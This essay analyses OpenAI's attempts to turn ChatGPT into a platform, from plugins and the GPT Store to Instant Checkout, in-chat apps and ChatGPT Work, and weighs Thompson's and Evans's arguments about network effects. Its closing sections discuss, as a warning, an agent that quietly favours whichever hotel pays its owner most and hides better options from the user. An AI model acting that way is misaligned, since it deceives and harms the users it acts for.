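Since 2023, OpenAI has repeatedly tried to make ChatGPT a place where people use other companies' services. If this works, OpenAI will control a route to customers as well as a model, which would reduce the weakness Choudary sees in selling access to its model. His known comments don't cover the products OpenAI built for this purpose, from the first plugins to ChatGPT Work, so judging them by his framework here is an inference.

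By the definition in *Platform Revolution*, ChatGPT has been a platform since it first let outside companies serve its users under OpenAI's rules. How powerful it can become depends on how much those companies need it.

### Plugins and the GPT Store

In March 2023, OpenAI launched plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services during a conversation. It started with 12 outside partners, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that the developer wrote a description of its API and the plugin's purpose. Users chose which plugins to switch on at the start of a chat, and the model read the descriptions and called a plugin when it seemed useful. In Stratechery's *The Accidental Consumer Tech Company*, the analyst Ben Thompson saw "a major shift in ambition" in the launch.

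To use a plugin, someone looking for a restaurant had to think of OpenTable before starting the chat, and could have opened OpenTable's own app instead. OpenAI discontinued plugins in April 2024, according to Coursera, and replaced them with GPTs.

GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people customise by writing instructions. In January 2024, OpenAI opened the GPT Store, where paying subscribers could search millions of them, as *OpenAI Expands Platform Play* reports. BetaKit's *OpenAI's GPT store launch is bigger than you think* predicted that the store would be bigger for entrepreneurs than Apple's App Store, partly because OpenAI had promised them a share of revenue. But a competitor can quickly copy a GPT that takes only an afternoon to write. *OpenAI's Nick Turley on transforming ChatGPT into an operating system*, an October 2025 interview with the head of ChatGPT, says that plugins and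 the GPT Store "didn't exactly take off".

### Instant Checkout and ChatGPT apps

In September 2025, OpenAI began letting American users buy things without leaving ChatGPT. They could buy from Etsy sellers, and Shopify said more than a million of its merchants would soon join (UTS, *After OpenAI's new 'buy it in ChatGPT' trial*, 2025). Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, was doubtful from the start. He pointed out that similar efforts by Google and Meta had never had much success, and that shoppers who want to explore a product need to see the retailer's website (Evans, *5 October 2025*, 2025).

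By March 2026 OpenAI was pulling back. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* explains that checkout was moving to merchants' own apps inside ChatGPT or back to their websites. When ChatGPT sends shoppers to a website, it does what search engines do. Jones (2026), a payments consultant, denied that the idea had failed and blamed the many things such a system must handle, including fraud, tax, liability and loyalty programmes. That explanation fits Choudary's emphasis on coordination.

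OpenAI introduced apps inside ChatGPT in October 2025 and has kept expanding them. The first came from Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow. In one demonstration, an employee asked Zillow for homes in Pittsburgh, got an interactive map inside the chat and then asked questions about it. Users can call up an app by naming it in a request, and ChatGPT asks them to approve the connection the first time, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk.

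That December, OpenAI opened submissions to developers in general. In *The Birth of a New Platform*, Haldar described building a simple app to try the system and compared the system to Apple's App Store in its early days. The tools were still immature, and it was unclear how developers would make money.

### ChatGPT Work and the September 2026 expansion

In June 2026, OpenAI was planning to turn ChatGPT into a "super app", according to *OpenAI's new 'super app' boss hopes to persuade users* (Nolan, 2026). The usual model is China's WeChat, which combines many services. The next month OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that carries out office tasks, some of them on a schedule in the background. It uses plugins to connect to Slack, Microsoft Teams, Google Drive and SharePoint, according to *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies* (Revell, 2026). An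 agent like this could find the latest draft of a contract in SharePoint, check in Slack whether finance has approved it, and remind the lawyers to read it.

ChatGPT Work brings OpenAI closer to the workflow layer, and it resembles the translator between incompatible programs in Choudary's construction example. But the files and messages stay in software from companies like Microsoft and Google, which could give their own assistants better access.

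ChatGPT Work could also succeed as a product without making ChatGPT a stronger platform. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that employees build and share with colleagues. A company with 50 such agents would find it hard to leave, but this lock-in would not create a network effect, because the agents would give other companies no reason to join. OpenAI also makes some of the plugins itself. Its *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes one that helps companies manage staff accounts.

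CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 OpenAI announced changes meant to make ChatGPT an app store for AI, with Adobe among the companies offering software in it. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків* that ChatGPT will start suggesting apps when it detects that one could help. Developers can add interactive panels for people to use while they chat. People can also use their ChatGPT identity in other companies' apps, and using their existing AI allowance there could save developers some of the cost of renting a model.

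### The case that developers will follow users

Thompson argued in Stratechery in October 2025 that OpenAI is trying to become "the Windows of AI". In the early 1980s, companies bought IBM's personal computer because they trusted IBM, and developers wrote software for its operating system, which came from Microsoft. By the time Apple released the Mac in 1984, that software had secured Microsoft's position.

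No company now has the hold over business that IBM had then, so Thompson thinks a new platform has to start as a hugely popular product. Developers then come "for free", because they cannot ignore its users. Apps that are missing from ChatGPT "simply will not exist" for those users, and developers will be responsible for making their apps work well there.

A very large audience can attract developers even if few people in it use apps. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in 100,000 of them paid $5 a month for the citation checker that cost $60,000 to build, the developer would have 12,000 customers and earn $576,000 a year after a 20% commission.

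Hagiu and Wright (2025), in *Could the GPT Store Turn ChatGPT into a Platform Powerhouse?*, were more cautious. They thought ChatGPT probably could not dominate by learning from its users' data, but saw potential in cross-side network effects like those between iPhone users and app developers. These effects were still weak, so OpenAI would have to turn the GPT Store into a full marketplace for AI applications. If it did, they thought its valuation at the time might be too low. OpenAI's valuation has risen a great deal since, but OpenAI has not built that marketplace, so the rise does little to confirm their argument.

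### The case that ChatGPT's hold is too weak

In February 2026, ChatGPT had 800–900 million weekly users, but only 5% of users paid, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Evans concluded in *How will OpenAI compete?* that most people use it a couple of times a week at most. The message count alone doesn't show that, because 1,000 messages a year is about 19 a week, which could mean two long chats or a couple of quick questions every day. Either way, most people were far from doing everything in ChatGPT.

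Evans's argument about network effects is stronger. People needed Windows because most software ran on it, and developers needed Windows because it had most of the users. ChatGPT has no such network effect. Its memory of past chats may stop a user from leaving, but it doesn't make ChatGPT more useful to anyone else.

Evans argues that even if apps in chatbots become popular, developers can serve both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with much less code than they need for iPhone and Android versions of an app. AI can write much of that code. Suppose adapting the citation checker for Gemini costs $5,000. The developer will do it as soon as Gemini's users are worth more than that, and the checker will then give lawyers no reason to prefer ChatGPT.

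Evans also expects services to resist, since "no-one wants to be someone else's dumb API call". Instacart, for example, makes all its profits from ads, which it couldn't show to people who ordered groceries without opening its app. According to Educated Guesswork, Amazon has sued Perplexity, whose AI browser can act inside customers' Amazon accounts.

### Usage, developer income and multihoming

If Thompson is right, people should use ChatGPT more often as it adds apps, and start tasks there that they used to start elsewhere. Evans would expect the audience to grow without people using ChatGPT much more often. The weekly audience has grown by at least a third since February, so people have not left ChatGPT for Google's and Meta's assistants the way they once left Netscape for Microsoft's browser. But the weekly total can't show whether Thompson or Evans is right, because it includes people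 who ask one question and people who work in ChatGPT all day without distinguishing between them.

For ChatGPT to succeed as a platform, outside developers must also earn enough to keep building. There is little evidence on their income, and what exists isn't encouraging. OpenAI promised a revenue share in January 2024, but almost two years later Haldar found that the question of payment was still open.

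Its advertising business has moved faster. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT ads reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in under 200 days, with tens of thousands of advertisers. That is about 2% of OpenAI's revenue. This growth shows that outside companies will pay to reach ChatGPT's users, but the cross-side network effect runs in only one direction, because few people open ChatGPT to see the ads.

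Thompson's comparison with Windows holds only if many developers build for ChatGPT first, or only for ChatGPT. The technology makes that less likely because it makes multihoming easier. ChatGPT apps use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software, which The Scholarly Kitchen's *How AI is transforming platform strategy beyond the hype* (2025) compares to USB-C. Haldar found that OpenAI has added its own conventions to MCP. A developer may therefore have to redo part of an app for another assistant, but can reuse much of the connection.

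Developers will also have other assistants to build for. Google, Microsoft and Apple all want to own the next platform, according to Axios' *OpenAI's push to make ChatGPT the new OS* (2025). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said he would bet against a winner-take-all market, even among consumers.

### Who would hold the power

MCP lets a service reuse its ChatGPT connection with other AI assistants, but the service can't take ChatGPT's users with it. Booking.com and Expedia both have apps in ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's users made a million hotel requests a month, one in 50 led to a booking, and each booking earned the travel site $30, those requests would be worth $600,000 a month. Most of that money would probably go to whichever site ChatGPT suggested first. Booking.com could connect the same software to Gemini, but the people making the requests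 would still be using ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore charge for the top position even if its model were no better than its rivals'.

Choudary's advice to "follow the scarcity" leads to the same conclusion. If good models are plentiful and connections are easy to build, customers are the scarce resource for a travel site.

Keen On America also reports that Choudary distinguishes people who work "above the algorithm", such as Uber's data scientists, from those "below it", such as its drivers, whose rates and access to jobs depend on the software. A travel site that got most of its customers from ChatGPT would be in much the same position as the drivers.

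Companies with customers of their own would be safer. Spotify's listeners already have its app, so it could leave ChatGPT without losing much, while a new music service might have nowhere else to find an audience. OpenAI's power over either company depends on keeping its users, who could switch to Gemini if paid placement made ChatGPT's suggestions noticeably worse.

### Pulse and the user's choice

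Choudary has commented on Pulse, a feature OpenAI previewed in autumn 2025 that does research overnight and presents personal updates in the morning. According to Keen On America's summary, he thinks we can't trust Big Tech with our "agentic future". By this account, today's platforms manipulate our attention but still let us choose what to click. When an agent decides for us, we lose that choice too, and companies that already hoard our data can extract even more from us.

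The warning is about agents that act for people, and Pulse is an early step towards them. Someone looking for a hotel in Lisbon on a search engine may see advertisers first, but can scroll past them and compare prices. An agent that books the room itself need not show the alternatives, so its owner could favour the hotel that pays the most without the customer noticing. Pulse only chooses what to show people, much as a news feed does, and they can ignore it.

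*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) makes a similar argument. It warns that agents controlled by today's dominant platforms, or by the firms trying to unseat them, will probably increase surveillance and lock-in. The paper calls for agents that users control, and for three measures to make them possible: public access to computing power and capable models, open standards, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

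Choudary sees more promise in India than in the United States or China. India is building digital public infrastructure, shared systems that many companies can use, and he says it lets people own their data and get paid when AI trains on it. The payments might be small, since if OpenAI gave a tenth of its $50 billion annualised revenue to its 1.2 billion weekly users, each would get about $4 a year. Control over the data could matter more, because people could leave ChatGPT more easily if they could take their history and preferences to another assistant.

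India's experience also suggests a limit to this approach. Its public payment network lets customers of different payment apps pay each other, but PhonePe and Google Pay have long handled most of its payments.

One reply to Choudary is that users can switch assistants, which should be easy if they use ChatGPT as lightly as Evans thinks. They can also set limits on an agent, for example by letting it buy train tickets under $80 but requiring it to ask before buying anything else. Limits work well for prices, which users see, but less well for selection. Someone who approves a $150 hotel may never learn that the agent passed over a better one for $120.

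The reply also exposes a tension between Choudary's warnings about OpenAI's weakness and the danger to users. If assistants are as interchangeable as he says models are, OpenAI can't exploit its users for long before they leave. Both warnings can be right only if people find it harder to switch assistants than developers find it to switch models, or if every assistant makes choices for users in the same way.
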